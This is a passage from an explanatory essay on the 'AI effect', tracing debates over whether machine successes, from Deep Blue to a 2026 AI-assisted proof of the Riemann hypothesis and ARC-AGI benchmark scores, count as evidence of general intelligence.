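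The habit Brooks described is also hard to defend. If scientists one day explain in detail how a grandmaster's brain finds a good move, it would be odd to conclude that the grandmaster had never been intelligent. An explanation of how a program works should not, by itself, count against the program's intelligence either.

### Why chess stopped being good evidence

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a clear version of the reply in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, using an ability that also works for other things. That makes a person's good play evidence of general intelligence. Programmers can build the skill into a machine directly, and in that case the same play is not evidence of general intelligence.

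Suppose half the members of a group have general intelligence, and one in ten of these plays chess well. If only one in a thousand of the others plays well, a good player has a 99 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. If one in ten of the others plays well too, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as for anyone in the group, so good play is not evidence of general intelligence. "General intelligence" means the same thing in both cases. Deep Blue showed that machines can be like the second case, while people are still like the first, so Hofstadter's different verdicts on Deep Blue and Kasparov are consistent.

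This answers the charge of circularity, because it leaves open what a machine could do to count as intelligent. But the original prediction was still wrong, and anyone who was sure that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess should be less sure about the next task they pick. The reply works best for machines that do one thing. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a language model can do many different things, so critics of language models need another argument.

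### Two questions for a new standard

When somebody rejects a machine's success, two questions help to tell evasion from learning. Did they state their standard before the machine succeeded? And would they apply it to people?

Kasparov's change of mind in 1996 does badly on both. It came only after he learned that Deep Blue had calculated the consequences of its pawn move. Chess players admire a grandmaster who calculates further than an opponent and do not say the resulting move took no intelligence.

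Newell, Shaw and Simon do much better because in 1958, nearly forty years before Deep Blue's victory, they required a machine to choose good moves for the right reasons. Teachers apply a similar standard when they ask pupils to show their working. Deep Blue was a great success at chess, but by this standard it failed as a simulation of thought.

The question about timing can be too strict. Nobody could learn from Deep Blue before it existed, so even someone who changes their mind honestly will state the new standard late. But they can say what the next machine would have to do, and accept the result when one does it.

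### Reactions to the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 gave many people the chance to do that. As recently as August, Howlett had written in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude "couldn't pull off" a proof. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that the forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than this, because many do not keep their numbers up to date.

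Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that this result was different from earlier ones. With other famous problems, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the ones that happened to be easy for it. But over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky's point, like that of the question about timing, was that a standard chosen beforehand is harder to explain away.

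*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, made fun of people who still would not be impressed. "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 phrase for language models that string likely words together without understanding them. So many readers missed the irony and criticized Aaronson for belittling the models that he added a note explaining it. He now considers the greatest remaining problem to be P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He says he has always ranked it first, so he at least was not inventing a new standard.

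In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, compared the result to Deep Blue's victory, an impressive use of brute force that led to little else. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that general intelligence had arrived.

One argument is that Alpöge guided the work for months, which a generally intelligent system would not have needed. Alpöge did choose the approach, though he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But mathematicians often need a colleague's or supervisor's guidance to prove a theorem, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason to deny that Claude did the work alone, but not to deny that it is generally intelligent.

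Marcus's other reason is stronger. Claude relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, so he did not devise this argument in response to the proof.

Yudkowsky partly agrees. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but he thinks this includes improving AI itself, while Marcus expects the benefits to stay mostly within mathematics. They disagree about how much important work produces results a machine can check. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Claude is a general language model that does many other things, even if its success in mathematics depended on special tools.

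### A proof that nobody understands

Other critics said that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that a proof nobody can follow does not provide it. This standard is much older than the proof, though it may look like one invented to keep a place for people. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published seven months before the proof, opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." McBurnett reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in a lecture in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. He especially valued finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof."

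Mathematicians have applied this standard to people too. Some complained that the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which two people produced using a computer, did not explain why the theorem is true.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, and that others could then check the argument without having to trust anyone. But they accept that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs, in which a machine can check every step, as the ideal, and they suggest that the large number of such proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal. The view that understanding matters more than certainty therefore passes both tests. Refusing to call the Riemann proof a proof, as the headline does by putting the word in quotation marks, looks more like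 a late change, because it was a proof under the ideal that mathematicians already had.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Guo (2026) suggests that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. This comes close to making Tesler's theorem official policy. It avoids a double standard by treating people and machines alike, but it fails the question about timing by design, because what counts will shrink each time the tools improve. That may be a sensible way to reward human effort, but it would be a poor way to judge intelligence, since the same work would count as less intelligent once a new model could reproduce more of it.

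### What experiments have found

Psychologists have studied something close to the AI effect, though not the effect itself. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports one survey and four experiments, with a total of 5,111 participants, on whether news about AI changes what people think is essential to being human. The survey sorted 20 attributes into "shared" ones, such as logic, memory and language, which people thought AI was capable of, and "distinctive" ones, such as humour, personality and beliefs, which they thought only humans were capable of.

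About 800 people took part in the main experiment, in two groups, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Both then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Further experiments examined whether participants were guessing what the researchers wanted or reacting to anything humanlike. Just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

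Participants did not rate the shared attributes any lower; they only gave more weight to the others. Tesler's saying implies that they would downgrade logic and language once machines had them. Participants also judged what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. A person can decide that humour is more essential to being human without thinking that it is a kind of intelligence, or that logic is not. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT, when most people had never talked to a capable language model.

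Later work suggests that the reaction depends on the machine's abilities. In experiments reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who saw a machine with social and emotional abilities came to see its mind as humanlike, and then judged actual people as less human. When the machine had abilities that people lack, the effect was weaker, and people contrasted humans with the machine instead of likening them to it.

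Judgements of art provide better evidence of a double standard. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated the creative value of art lower, and reported weaker emotional reactions to it, when they believed that AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who think that only humans can be creative. They seem to have been protecting that belief, as the charge of evasion would predict. A more direct test of the AI effect would be to ask people whether a task takes intelligence, both before and after they learn that a machine can do it.

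### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet's 2019 paper also proposed a standard that no single game could satisfy. He distinguished skill at a task from efficiency at acquiring new skills, and argued that intelligence is the second. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score says little unless we know what it cost. Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks, the idea is

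intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

The difficulty of generalising is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. By this measure, a system that masters an unfamiliar task after little practice is more intelligent than one that needs a lot of practice to reach the same level. DeepMind's Atari program, for example, practised each game far more than the human tester did, but the tester had spent a lifetime learning how objects move, which counts as prior knowledge in the formula. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it relies on measures of information that no program can compute in general.

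Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles and depend only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised answers should be of little use. Early language models did badly, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which could reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent.

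A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 24.03 per cent in the 2025 competition and 91.25 per cent in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, though model scores were far higher a few months later.

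| Model | Shared setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the shared setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, even with its reasoning setting at "none".

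According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when it kept its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and it acknowledged that Astra had surpassed them on this measure. But the measure counts only the actions Astra takes in the new game, not the vast amount of material it learned from beforehand. Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person therefore depends on whether that earlier learning is counted.

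### Is each new test a moved goalpost?

The foundation invites this criticism by saying that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence, and that they must advance as AI does. If the testers look for whatever machines still can't do, and replace each test soon after machines pass it, they seem to be applying Tesler's theorem.

The defence is that the tests have changed but the definition has not. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The Decoder reported at the time that Chollet thought a true AGI would eventually solve the test, since ordinary people can. Both statements can be true, because systems that are not generally intelligent may also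 pass a test that every AGI would pass. Chollet has also said that the series should stop when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI will have arrived.

That makes the series fairer than the criticism suggests, though the rule depends heavily on the ingenuity of the people looking for tasks. A clever designer might always find some odd weakness in an AI system, just as researchers kept finding positions that KataGo misjudged, and people have them too.

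The shared setup has the advantage of treating every developer's model alike, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. But the human players did not have to forget their reasoning between moves and rely on notes, so the developer's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people.

The next version may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people could do the tasks in all the earlier versions. If most people could not pass the new one, failing it would not show that a machine lacks the general intelligence ordinary people have.

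### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They pointed out that no person is perfect or an expert in everything, so it is unreasonable to demand this of a machine. We judge other people's intelligence by what they can do across many subjects, and they thought we should judge the models the same way.

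Those who disagree usually point to abilities that nearly every person has. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compared models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person who could not remember anything new from one day to the next would be severely disabled, so we apply this standard to people too. But we would still say that such a person had some intelligence, and Chen and colleagues could fairly ask why a model with the same deficit should not count.

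The two sides agree on much of the evidence but differ over whether "general" means competent at many things now, or able to go on learning new ones as people do. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those either side assessed and, judging by their ARC scores, also seem to learn unfamiliar games quickly. But the foundation says only that Astra is progress towards generalisation, and notes that its games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the world.

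Critics also make the opposite charge, that developers lower the bar to declare success. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the ARC score of 99.9 per cent but, as EconoTimes (2026) points out, gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of realistic work tasks. The ARC score was genuine, but it did not show whether Astra met OpenAI's definition.

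Developers can also have money at stake in the definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. The target is demanding, but profit depends on prices, customers and competitors as well as on what a system can do. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

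A developer who presents high exam scores as proof of general intelligence makes the same mistake as those who expected a champion chess program to be able to think about anything. A person who scores highly usually has many other abilities that nobody tested, but a machine may not, so those abilities have to be tested too.
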